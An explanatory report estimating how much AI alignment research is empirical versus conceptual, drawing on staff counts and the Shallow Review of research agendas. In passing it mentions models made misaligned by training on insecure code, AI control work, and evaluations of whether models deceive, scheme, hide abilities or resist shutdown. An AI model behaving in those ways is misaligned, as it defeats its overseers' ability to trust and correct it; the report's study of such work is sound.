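# How Much Alignment Research Is Empirical and How Much Is Conceptual: The Estimates and Their Limits

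## What is counted, and in what units

AI alignment research is technical and conceptual work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Some researchers run experiments on AI models, others prove theorems about idealised reasoners, and others write arguments about what could go wrong with future systems and what would count as a solution. No official figures exist on how many people do each kind of work. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, divides research into basic research, applied research and experimental development, and an experiment on a language model and a philosophical essay can both count as basic research.

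People usually want these figures to help them allocate resources. Gavin, one of the compilers of the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas*, opens it by remarking that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one, and adds that most existing maps of the field were too old to help. People also disagree about the value of conceptual alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that some think it is basically the only kind that matters and others think it is basically irrelevant. On the Alignment Forum, a website that hosts much of the field's discussion, adamShimi complained in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that applied work had "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige. Seven years earlier, by his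 account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing conceptual work, had been pretty much the whole field. He gave no figures, though whether funders believe him might well affect how they spend their money.

### Experiment, proof and argument

Empirical work is research whose main conclusions rest on data from experiments on AI systems or observations of them. One of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on computer code with security holes and found that the models became notably misaligned. A project like this involves collecting the faulty code, further training the models on it, asking them questions unrelated to programming, scoring the answers, and repeating the process with sound code to check that the security holes caused the misalignment. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career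 advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says such work involves a lot of programming and machine learning engineering, though the people who lead the research generally program less.

In formal theory, the main conclusions rest on definitions and proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. They treated the probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can bet. They defined a good reasoner as one whose prices no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited gain while risking only a limited loss, and proved that a computable procedure meets this standard. The result is known as logical induction. Someone doing this kind of work proposes a definition, looks for a counterexample, repairs the definition and tries the proof again, and doesn't need to run an AI model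 to do so.

Conceptual work is research whose main conclusions rest on argument. It includes clarifying a concept, setting out a threat model (an account of how harm would come about) and criticising a plan. A recent example is *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026). They examined how other researchers use the word "alignment", asking in each case what is to be aligned and with what. They sorted the answers into three ideals and looked for cases where the ideals conflict. For instance, training a model to make fewer things up should please researchers who worry about misinformation, but those who worry about an AI takeover may object because it makes the model more competent. In response to the objection that they offer no keyword counts, citation analyses or surveys, they argue that researchers need to know what the disagreements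 are before they can tell whether a measurement captures them. Since the paper reports no experiment that critics could rerun, they can check it by looking for a fourth ideal or a bad inference.

These labels apply to individual pieces of research. adamShimi made the same point about his own categories when a MIRI researcher asked where the institute's software experiments fell. He answered that the experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual. A count that gives each person a single label therefore loses information, since the same person may write a conceptual essay and later run an experiment.

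### Two senses of "conceptual"

In its narrow sense, "conceptual" covers only informal argument. Carlsmith classifies research by how other people can check it. For some work, they can see whether a number improved. For what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can compare a hypothesis with data or go through a proof. Conceptual research is the remaining work, which people can check only by thinking about it and arguing. The classification doesn't depend on the skill that went into the work. Einstein's relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could check it by prediction and mathematics. He adds in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that conceptual research is broader than philosophy and also includes forecasting the future of AI.

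Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use the word in much the same way. They define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, nobody can in practice verify the answer, and one has to rely heavily on argument. Since they could not mark final answers right or wrong, they tested AI models by having experts rate 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions and comparing the models' ratings with the experts'. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the material as informal arguments in domains where people contest the conclusion but can still judge the quality of a single argument.

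The wide sense of "conceptual" also includes formal theory. 80,000 Hours places most technical safety research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical, and its "theoretical" end includes both conceptual and mathematical work. According to the guide, even the more conceptual approaches tend to rely heavily on formal frameworks, which is a fair reason not to separate the two. adamShimi also uses "conceptual" in the wide sense, since he counts logical induction as a big example.

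Logical induction shows that the boundary is hard to draw. Carlsmith also lists it as conceptual, although he says that results open to formal checking do not count. He explains that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in capturing an intuitive idea in exact terms, and no proof can establish that those terms capture the right idea. Someone coding papers by his rule would have to decide whether the main contribution of each mathematical paper is the theorem or the definition. The rule also depends on the date. He counts proposals such as AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, as conceptual because nobody could test them properly when they appeared in 2018. He says they would have counted as empirical if researchers had been able to test them at once. Classifying a paper by what its own conclusions rest on gives the same answer in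 any year.

In the comments under adamShimi's post, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wondered whether "conceptual" simply meant talking openly about superintelligence, and "applied" meant talking about existing algorithms. adamShimi agreed that the clusters look like that but thought the difference in method also mattered. Rob Bensinger of MIRI preferred two scales, one running from whiteboards to code and the other from today's kind of AI to some new kind. Sources that report a split rarely specify which meaning they use. A source that puts "theory" at 20 percent of the field and one that puts "conceptual" work at 10 percent may be describing the same people.

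### Units of effort

The simplest measure is a headcount, the number of individuals who contributed to research, preferably counted on a fixed date. The OECD warns that anyone who works for two organizations will probably be counted twice, so the total is better read as a number of jobs. The full-time equivalent (FTE) corrects for this by dividing the hours someone spent on research in a year by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works. An employee who spends 30 percent of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE, and one who works for half the year and spends 40 percent of that time on research counts as 0.2. By convention, volunteers are included and nobody exceeds 1 FTE, however many posts they hold.

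Whether a count uses people or full-time equivalents (FTEs) matters in a field with many part-timers. In the 2023 review, Gavin estimated that EleutherAI, an open research collective, had about 12 FTEs plus around 50 part-time volunteers working on interpretability. That is roughly 62 people, or about 17 FTEs if each volunteer gave a tenth of a working year.

FTE figures for alignment, though, seldom come from time records. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese, who made the count, says he guessed what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organization worked on AI safety. FTEs also measure only human labor. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do risk-reducing work at the level of human experts, output made by AI or with its help might far exceed what people produce unaided, and a staff count would miss nearly all of that output.

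Counting money includes salaries, computing, offices and everything else a group pays for, and it can reverse a ranking by staff. Gavin's entry for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, gives 10 FTEs and $145,000, while his entry for a team studying interactions between language models gives 4 FTEs and about $300,000. Timaeus is two and a half times as large by staff but about half as large by money. Figures like these are often the best available, but at $14,500 per FTE, the Timaeus figure can hardly cover a year of salaries, so it probably leaves out some funding or covers only part of a year.

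Papers are easy to count, but the count depends on what venues tend to publish. adamShimi wrote in 2021 that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research, apart from some in workshops. Much of it appeared on the Alignment Forum instead, so a count of conference papers would leave it out. Measuring research by computing power would undercount conceptual work even more, since an essay needs almost none. Carlsmith thinks that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than research on making AI more capable, but he expects the amount to rise fast if researchers have to repeat the first and largest stage of a model's training to study it.

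To see how the choice of unit affects the estimate, suppose a field consists of two teams of five people. The experimental team works full time, spends $1 million on salaries and $2 million on computing, and publishes twelve short papers a year. The conceptual team has three full-time and two half-time members, spends $0.8 million on salaries at the same rates and nothing on computing, and publishes four long papers a year.

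| Unit (invented figures) | Experimental team | Conceptual team | Conceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| FTEs | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Papers | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Money | $3.0 million | $0.8 million | 21% |
| Computing | $2.0 million | $0 | 0% |

All five percentages are correct. The first is useful to a student wondering how many colleagues she would have, and the fourth to a donor asking where the money goes. The shares can also change when the work does not. If the price of computing halves, for example, the conceptual share of money rises from 21 to 29 percent. If one of the full-time members of the conceptual team spends the year proving theorems, the conceptual share of FTEs is 44 percent in the wide sense and 33 percent in the narrow one.

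### The choice of total

A share also depends on the total used, and the possible totals differ greatly in size. Alignment is usually the smallest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists it as one line of AI safety work, beside AI control, which aims to constrain harmful behaviour, and interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model. Gavin had wanted to cover only technical alignment, but he widened the scope to the technical safety of advanced AI after people pointed out that he would otherwise exclude most of the work going on, including evaluations of what models can do. Published papers give a similar impression. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a study of three large machine learning conferences, interpretability is the biggest kind of safety research and alignment training comes second.

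"AI safety" is a broader category still than "technical AI safety" because it includes policy and governance. McAleese's estimates for 2025 are roughly 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. If the number of people doing conceptual alignment research stays fixed, counting both groups instead of only the technical one cuts their share by almost half. But policy analysis also rests largely on argument, so a careless count could classify it as conceptual and push the share up.

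The spread is even wider for papers. The conference study found 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, by authors at any institution. The *AI safety* figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) include 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone for the same six years. Part of the gap arises because ETO's figures are not confined to three conferences, but a single university could hardly exceed the whole conference total unless ETO's "AI safety" category were also much broader.

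The size of the alignment field depends on how "alignment" is defined. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals: that a system reliably does what its developers want, that it does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. The first is broad enough to include a large part of the AI industry. Gavin listed the training methods that make language models helpful and inoffensive as "prosaic alignment" and put them at about 1,000 FTEs, though he called this not really an agenda. If everything else in a count came to 500 FTEs, including that one entry would cut every other share to a third of what it was. The popular comparison between alignment researchers and researchers who make AI more capable has a related problem. According to *Defining alignment research*, most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance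 in narrow domains.

### The kinds of evidence

Some estimators add up the staff at each organization, which measures the size of the field more easily than its split between empirical and conceptual work. Others list research agendas, meaning lines of work with shared aims or methods, and attach a rough number of FTEs to each. In hand-coded samples, people read papers and assign each to a category by a written rule. Software can sort thousands of papers, far more than anyone could read. Grant records show what donors paid for, but not what AI companies spend on their own researchers. Surveys, job advertisements and the intake of training programmes indicate what researchers say they do and what employers want. With any of these sources, whoever does the counting must decide how to classify projects that mix experiment, proof and argument.

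## Counting staff, organization by organization

Stephen McAleese has counted the people working on AI safety twice, in 2022 and in September 2025, by listing organizations and estimating the staff of each. The later count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, found 604 FTEs doing technical work at 67 active organizations. McAleese wanted to measure how fast the field was growing, so he didn't report how it divides between experiment, proof and argument, but he published the full table with a category for each organization. Adding up the categories puts about 2 percent of the technical staff at organizations with a theoretical label, or about 7 percent if a handful of mixed categories are included. These are shares of technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment, and they include formal theory.

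### How the count works

McAleese first made a list of organizations. He searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, and received data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. To estimate each organization's FTEs, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn, its output, and the people associated with it. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large AI companies, he relied more on their research agendas and outputs, and counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He then gave each organization one category and added up the rows.

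The 2022 count used much the same method and came to about 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical ones. It could not separate empirical from conceptual work, because McAleese counted both machine learning and conceptual research as technical. He also gave a range for each organization, which shows how uncertain the guesses were. His point estimates for technical research added up to 277, the lower bounds to 99 and the upper bounds to 558.

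McAleese gave no ranges in 2025, but his guesses are probably not much firmer. One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs hackathons and research programmes, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese confirmed the mistake and replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. This removed 20 FTEs, more than the total for all the groups labelled theoretical. The active rows in the corrected table do add up to 604, although there are 66 of them, not 67.

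### The split by category

| Category in the 2025 table | Active FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of what models can do | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Forecasting, and monitoring of models' written reasoning | 9 | 1% |
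| Six mixed categories | 28 | 5% |
| Agent foundations and theory | 12 | 2% |

The 12 FTEs in the bottom row belong to four groups. CORAL (2 FTEs), Dovetail Research (5) and Orthogonal (1) work on agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means for something to be an agent with goals. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC (4), is labeled "theoretical AI safety research". All of this work is closer to formal theory than to informal argument, so the 2 percent is a conceptual share only in the wide sense. McAleese has no category for informal argument. Someone employed to write threat models is counted under their employer's label, so the table can't give a conceptual share in the narrow sense.

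The mixed categories are interdisciplinary research (10 FTEs), multi-agent alignment (11), value learning (3), the risk that AI locks in bad values or institutions (2), the safety of brain-like AI (1) and provably safe AI (1). Adding them brings the conceptual total to 40 FTEs, or 6.6 percent. This is a generous count because it treats everyone in these categories as conceptual, though some of the groups also run experiments. The total excludes the 5 FTEs at Epoch AI, which McAleese lists under forecasting, because Epoch's work relies largely on data. Carlsmith would count some forecasting as conceptual, but including all of Epoch would raise the share by less than one percentage point.

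Much more depends on the miscellaneous category, which holds 190 FTEs at 15 organizations. McAleese describes it as mostly empirical work that is hard to categorize. If a tenth of it is conceptual, that adds 19 FTEs, and the two shares rise to 5.1 and 9.8 percent. If almost half is conceptual, which is about the most that "mostly empirical" allows, the higher share rises to 22 percent. The table isn't enough to choose between these figures. About 78 of the 190 FTEs belong to MATS, Apart Research, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train or host researchers. Those researchers' work changes with each intake, and the training programmes' own data are a better guide to it.

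The table marks MIRI's technical research, with 10 FTEs in agent foundations, as having ended in 2024. The closure removed almost half the staff in the theoretical categories but less than 2 percent of the whole field. If the research had continued, the theoretical groups would have 22 of 614 FTEs, or 3.6 percent, and the higher share would be 8.1 percent. MIRI now appears in McAleese's non-technical table as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs, so the technical total excludes any conceptual research its staff still do.

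MIRI is only part of the reason theory's share of the field shrank. The organizations in the table that started in 2024 or 2025 have 107 FTEs in total, and McAleese classed none of these organizations as agent foundations or theory. In his 2022 figures, MIRI and ARC together had 12 of 277 FTEs, or 4.3 percent. The number of people at theoretical organizations therefore seems to have stayed about the same while the rest of the field more than doubled. This fits adamShimi's complaint that applied work had dwarfed conceptual work, at least for people employed by organizations.

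The 2025 table is a poor guide to the share in the years when, by adamShimi's account, MIRI was pretty much the whole field. McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its present size, so he counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. On that assumption, MIRI had 10 of 56 FTEs in 2015, or 18 percent. A commenter who was around at the time recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. With a total of 30, MIRI's share would be a third, if it really had ten researchers then.

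### Who is missing, and how much it matters

Omitting people from the count biases the conceptual share only if they split between empirical and conceptual work differently from the people McAleese counted. If 2 percent of the counted staff and 2 percent of an omitted group do conceptual work, adding that group leaves the share at 2 percent.

The most obvious gap is at the large AI companies. The 2025 table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and one reader was surprised that the first two were so low. Another commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating these companies, and added that many employees might work on safety some of the time without belonging to a safety team.

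Another tally suggests that the gap is big. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined workforce. McAleese counts 85 at the first three and does not list xAI, where the team reportedly has two or three people. Olson's tally is probably broader, since any hiring in the six months between the two counts could hardly explain a fourfold difference. Mentat notes that her tally leaves "safety" undefined, and that alignment research, attacks on models to find weaknesses, content moderation and policy are different jobs.

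If Olson's figure is right and all the extra staff do empirical work, the theoretical groups' share falls from 2.0 to 1.3 percent. But if just six of the 288 extra people did conceptual work, the share would stay at 2 percent, and if 19 did, the higher share would stay at 6.6 percent. The companies probably pull the conceptual share down, because much of their safety work involves training and testing models, but the effect is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

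The count also misses people who do safety research without calling it that. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organizations that present themselves as AI safety organizations, which he thought left out a lot of work in universities and Chinese institutes. He also put CHAI's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where the table has 10. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. Nearly all such people are experimenters, so leaving them out makes the conceptual share too high. Leaving out university philosophers and decision theorists whose work bears on alignment has the opposite effect, but there are probably far fewer of them.

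McAleese's own revisions give some idea of the overall undercount. A commenter noted that the new post raised the estimates for past years, which suggested that each count leaves out people who are included in the next. The commenter estimated that the true 2025 total could be 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that he had added organizations, but that part of the rise came from the assumption of constant size. Taken at face value, the commenter's adjustment gives a field of roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. If none of the additional people did conceptual work, the higher share would be between 3.3 and 4.4 percent.

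Giving each organization a single category mostly hides conceptual work. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, and all 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) count as evaluations. McAleese lists Google DeepMind under miscellaneous, but *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, reports that parts of the company work on agent foundations and debate. AISI had a dedicated alignment team, and some of its members have since left to help start a nonprofit that works on both theory and experiments.

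Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, since a theoretical group may run experiments, but the possible error is much smaller. If all four theoretical groups did only experiments, the count of conceptual researchers would fall by 12 FTEs. If the other 592 FTEs spent only 5 percent of their time on conceptual work, the count would rise by about 30. The 5 percent figure is invented, but it doesn't seem high for researchers who have to decide what to test and why it would matter.

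McAleese's 2025 table also lists almost no one who works alone. The only two individuals in it are Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, with one FTE each. In 2022 his largest row was "Other", with 80 researchers. These were people who posted on the Alignment Forum but did not work at any organization on his list, including independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes. The 2025 table has no such row. Much conceptual research appears on the Alignment Forum, so the missing people are probably more likely to do conceptual work than the field as a whole. If 80 of them still exist and half do conceptual work, adding them would more than triple the theoretical share of the count. However, some may already be in the table through MATS or another programme.

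Finally, the non-technical table probably includes some conceptual research. Seventeen of its organizations, with 161 FTEs, are labeled "research". They include the Center on Long-Term Risk, Forethought and AI Impacts, which all publish arguments and forecasts about advanced AI. Much of the rest is policy research or has little to do with alignment. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 of the 161 FTEs, told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI. If a tenth of the 161 FTEs go to conceptual alignment research, about 16 belong in the technical count.

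The next table shows how each change affects the published figures. The lower share counts only agent foundations and theory, and the higher share also includes the mixed categories.

| Change to the 2025 count | Total FTEs | Lower share | Higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| MIRI's technical research continues | 614 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| A tenth of the miscellaneous category is conceptual | 604 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
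| Large companies have 373 safety staff, and the extra staff are all empirical | 892 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Staff in the remaining categories spend 5% of their time on conceptual work | 604 | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| 80 independents join the count, half of them conceptual | 684 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 conceptual researchers move over from non-technical groups | 620 | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| The last four changes together | 988 | 9.9% | 12.6% |

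The lower share is very uncertain, because several of these changes more than double it and each rests on a guess about a few dozen people. It is much more certain that most of the work is empirical. For conceptual work to make up half of the 604 FTEs, nearly half of the people outside the theoretical and mixed categories would have to be doing it, and that group includes the staff of interpretability companies and evaluation groups.

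### A smaller field in 2026

McAleese's 2025 post seems to be the latest full count. The sharpest competing account is *PSA*, which claims in its title that almost nobody is directly working on aligning superintelligent AI. Its two writers give no figures but name the groups they know of: ARC, probably a new organization called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people in universities or working independently. They class most of the rest of AI safety as indirect work, including evaluations, control, policy and the study of how models become misaligned. They say some work on making current models behave well might also help.

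That definition excludes most experimenters, so theorists make up a large part of the alignment field as it defines it. One commenter disputed the definition at length, estimating that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including researchers who study how to supervise capable models, how training generalises and what goes on inside a network. Another asked why ARC's speculative approach to interpretability should count when work on existing methods did not. The post's writers conceded that the title was unnecessarily provocative and that they had no strong view on where to draw the line.

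If the alignment field has 300 FTEs, as the commenter estimates, and includes all the theoretical and mixed groups in McAleese's table, then the 12 FTEs are 4 percent of the field and the 40 FTEs are 13 percent. These shares are twice those for technical AI safety as a whole.

### Research done by AI systems

Staff counts treat a person's working year as a unit of effort, which becomes harder to defend as AI systems take on more of the research. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) expects people to hand over more and more of the core research enterprise to AI systems. He was writing about the launch of Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, announces heavy investment in automating research. Resolution's founding researchers come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which McAleese files under evaluations and interpretability respectively.

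Team pages are becoming a worse guide to how much research an organization does, and Resolution shows why. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organization says it expects to need further growth in "compute and/or humans". McAleese's method counts FTEs, so it would register growth if Resolution spent its next million dollars on researchers, but not if it spent the money on running AI agents, even if the agents did as much work. Olson's tally would miss the agents' work too.

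The effect on the conceptual share depends on which kind of research AI speeds up most. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* makes a case for theory. Automated research produces many possible directions, and Resolution's founders think a principled approach gives better ways to choose among them. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". If they are right, a small group of theorists could direct a lot of automated research. Informal argument is less promising on this account, because people can check it only by thinking it through. Experiments with a clear score are also easy to hand over to AI, because an agent can run one, read the result and try again.

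McAleese's table lists 604 FTEs, 40 of them at theoretical or mixed groups. Suppose agents tripled the output of everyone else and did nothing for those 40. Conceptual work would fall from 6.6 to 2.3 percent of the total. If agents instead tripled only the output of the 12 FTEs in agent foundations and theory, it would rise to 10.2 percent. A count of staff could not distinguish the two cases, because the number of people in each category is the same in both.

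## Adding up estimates for each research agenda

Counting by research agenda should find some of the theorists who are missed when each organization gets a single label. The most detailed attempt is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of the annual review that Gavin helped compile in 2023. It sorts about 800 links to papers and posts under 74 agendas and gives a rough number of FTEs for most agendas. Simply adding these numbers gives 14 to 73 FTEs under "Theory", out of 1,142 to 2,872 in all, or about 2 percent. Like the shares from McAleese's staff count, this is a share of technical AI safety and includes formal theory.

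### How Arb Research compiled the review

The review covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. It leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and AI rights. Its candidates were preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and posts about AI on the related site LessWrong. Software narrowed the candidates, and people then went through what remained.

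They call the review shallow because they specialize in almost none of the work it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the compilers then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Some errors still got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that three of the titles listed for it and a critique of its work did not exist, and suspected a language model had made them up. The entry now has the right titles.

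The FTE figures are best treated as informed guesses. The methods section describes in detail how the compilers gathered and sorted links, but not how they arrived at these figures. Different members of the team also worked on different agendas, so one person's "10 to 50" may not mean quite the same as another's.

### What changes when the unit is an agenda

Arb Research can define an agenda by its leaders, its methods or its aims. Some agendas are tightly run, like Anthropic's work on tracing circuits inside language models. Others have no leader, and the people working on them may not think of themselves as a group.

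Counting by research agenda can separate teams within the same organization. McAleese counted everyone at the UK's AI Security Institute under evaluations, including its alignment team. The review puts that team in its theory branch, under an agenda called asymptotic guarantees, with 5 to 10 FTEs. The team tries to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data, training time and model capacity.

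The drawback is that agendas overlap. Most people are on only one organization's payroll, but a researcher can contribute to several agendas, and one paper can belong to three. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for example, appears under asymptotic guarantees, under debate, and under methods that use existing models to align new ones. Of these, only asymptotic guarantees is in the theory branch.

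### The sum

Eight of the nine theory agendas have an FTE figure:

| Theory agenda | What its researchers try to do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Show how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Describe goals in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware or type of model | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that safety procedures work given enough resources | 5–10 |
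| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of networks and use them to predict rare behaviour | 1–10 |
| Behavior alignment theory | Prove when powerful systems would seek power or resist shutdown | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Find obstacles to building systems that accept correction | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how different minds arrive at translatable concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and AI | 3 |
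| Total | | 14–73 |

The post gives no figure for the ninth, agent foundations, which is probably the best-known theoretical agenda in the field. *Theory*, the overview of the branch on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, lists ten papers for agent foundations but no staff figures. Eight agendas in other branches also lack a figure, including debate, character training, and the written specifications that tell models how to behave.

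Three agendas in the other branches have open-ended estimates of "100+": safeguards that filter a model's inputs and outputs, evaluations of what models can do, and red-teaming, which means attacking models to find weaknesses. The table below counts each of these as 100 in both columns, and agendas without a figure as zero. "Black-box" agendas work with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" agendas look inside the model.

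| Branch | Agendas with a figure | Low total | High total | Links listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 8 | 14 | 73 | 65 |
| Black-box safety, without iterative alignment | 16 | 311 | 915 | 204 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 384 | 934 | 202 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 12 | 115 | 13 |
| Make AI solve it | 4 | 20 | 80 | 25 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 40 | 65 | 62 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | 690 | 183 |
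| Total | 63 | 1,142 | 2,872 | 754 |
| Iterative alignment | 1 | 500 | 500 | 18 |
| Total with iterative alignment | 64 | 1,642 | 3,372 | 772 |

Iterative alignment has its own row because it is so much larger than anything else. It consists of adjusting a model by optimising its output. At most AI companies, the teams that turn raw language models into products do this work. Arb Research puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Without iterative alignment, theory makes up 1.2 percent of the total if every range is at its low end, and 2.5 percent if every range is at its high end. Including iterative alignment at 500 FTEs lowers these shares to 0.9 and 2.2 percent. If the true number is 2,000, theory's share at the middle of the ranges is about 1.1 percent.

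Adding an estimate for agent foundations makes less difference. If it had 1 to 10 FTEs, like most neighbouring agendas, the share at the midpoints would rise from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. Even if it had 30 FTEs, more than the highest estimate for any other theory agenda, the share would rise only to 3.6 percent.

Much of the total is not alignment in the narrow sense, so a stricter count could drop the evaluations and white-box branches, along with AI control. Theory would then have 5.5 percent of the remaining FTEs at the midpoints. But that figure also leaves out iterative alignment, which belongs in a count of alignment research, and adding it back lowers theory's share to 3.4 percent.

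### Overlaps and extremes

The totals of 1,142 and 2,872 can't be read as the smallest and largest possible sizes of the field, because the same people may be counted in several entries and the ranges are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* acknowledges that people and work can appear in several places in the tree. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" are each listed with 30 to 60 FTEs, and the same ten people are named under both. One of them is the chief executive of Anthropic, who presumably spends little time on either. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five white-box agendas. The theory agendas also overlap, on a smaller scale. The only person named under tiling agents, Abram Demski, is also named under agent foundations, and John Wentworth is named under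 both natural abstractions and behavior alignment theory.

Listing a person under two entries doesn't inflate the total if the compilers split that person's time between them, as a proper FTE count would, but they don't say whether they did. The size of the total suggests that they often didn't. Its midpoint of 2,007 is more than three times McAleese's 604, though the review also covers many academics and company researchers whom he left out.

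Duplication changes theory's share only if its rate differs between theory and the other agendas. If half of the FTEs outside theory are duplicates and none of theory's are, theory's share at the midpoints rises from 2.2 to 4.2 percent. If half of theory's are duplicates and no others are, it falls to 1.1 percent. Duplication is probably worse outside theory, because the empirical agendas are finely divided. For example, four separate evaluation agendas cover closely related questions about whether models deceive, scheme, hide their abilities or know that they are being tested.

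Theory has 14 FTEs only if all eight of its agendas are at the bottom of their ranges. The lowest share that the ranges allow, 0.5 percent, also requires every other agenda to be at the top of its range. The highest, 6.1 percent, requires the theory agendas to be at the top and all the others at the bottom. Both extremes are possible but very unlikely.

One way to get a more realistic interval is to assume that the true number for each agenda is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and that the errors are unrelated. High and low errors then partly cancel out. Theory would have 33 to 54 FTEs in nine cases out of ten, and its share would be 1.6 to 2.7 percent.

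That is too narrow, because the errors are probably related. Six of the eight theory agendas have the same range, 1 to 10, which looks like a default for anything small. If the compilers tend to undercount small agendas, all six estimates will be too low. If, at the other extreme, all the theory figures are too high or too low together while errors elsewhere cancel out, theory has between 17 and 70 FTEs in nine cases out of ten, or 0.9 to 3.4 percent.

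| Assumption | Theory share without iterative alignment | Theory share with iterative alignment at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory at its lowest, everything else at its highest | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Every range at its low end | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Every range at its midpoint | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Every range at its high end | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Theory at its highest, everything else at its lowest | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated errors, nine cases in ten | 1.6–2.7% | 1.3–2.2% |
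| Theory errors move together, nine cases in ten | 0.9–3.4% | 0.7–2.8% |

The last row is the safest to use, but it still assumes that the ranges are sound. It also leaves out agent foundations and any uneven overlap, and accounting for either would probably raise the estimated share a little.

A range of 1 to 10 can also be read as an order-of-magnitude guess, which makes 3 as reasonable a midpoint as 5.5. Reading every range in the review this way lowers theory's expected size from about 44 to 34 FTEs. Its share falls only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent, because the estimates for the other agendas fall too.

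### Argument outside the theory branch

Some of the work listed in the theory branch is at least partly empirical, so the branch is not the same as conceptual work, even in the wide sense. For instance, the natural abstractions entry includes a paper that compares how different neural networks represent the same data.

A lot more conceptual work is listed outside theory. "Multi-agent first", a branch on systems in which many AIs and people interact, includes arguments that AI should be aligned with social roles or civic principles rather than individual preferences. Five of its six agendas look conceptual, and the sixth builds tools for testing groups of AI systems. Adding those five to theory brings the total to 44 to 123 FTEs, or 4.2 percent of the field at the midpoints.

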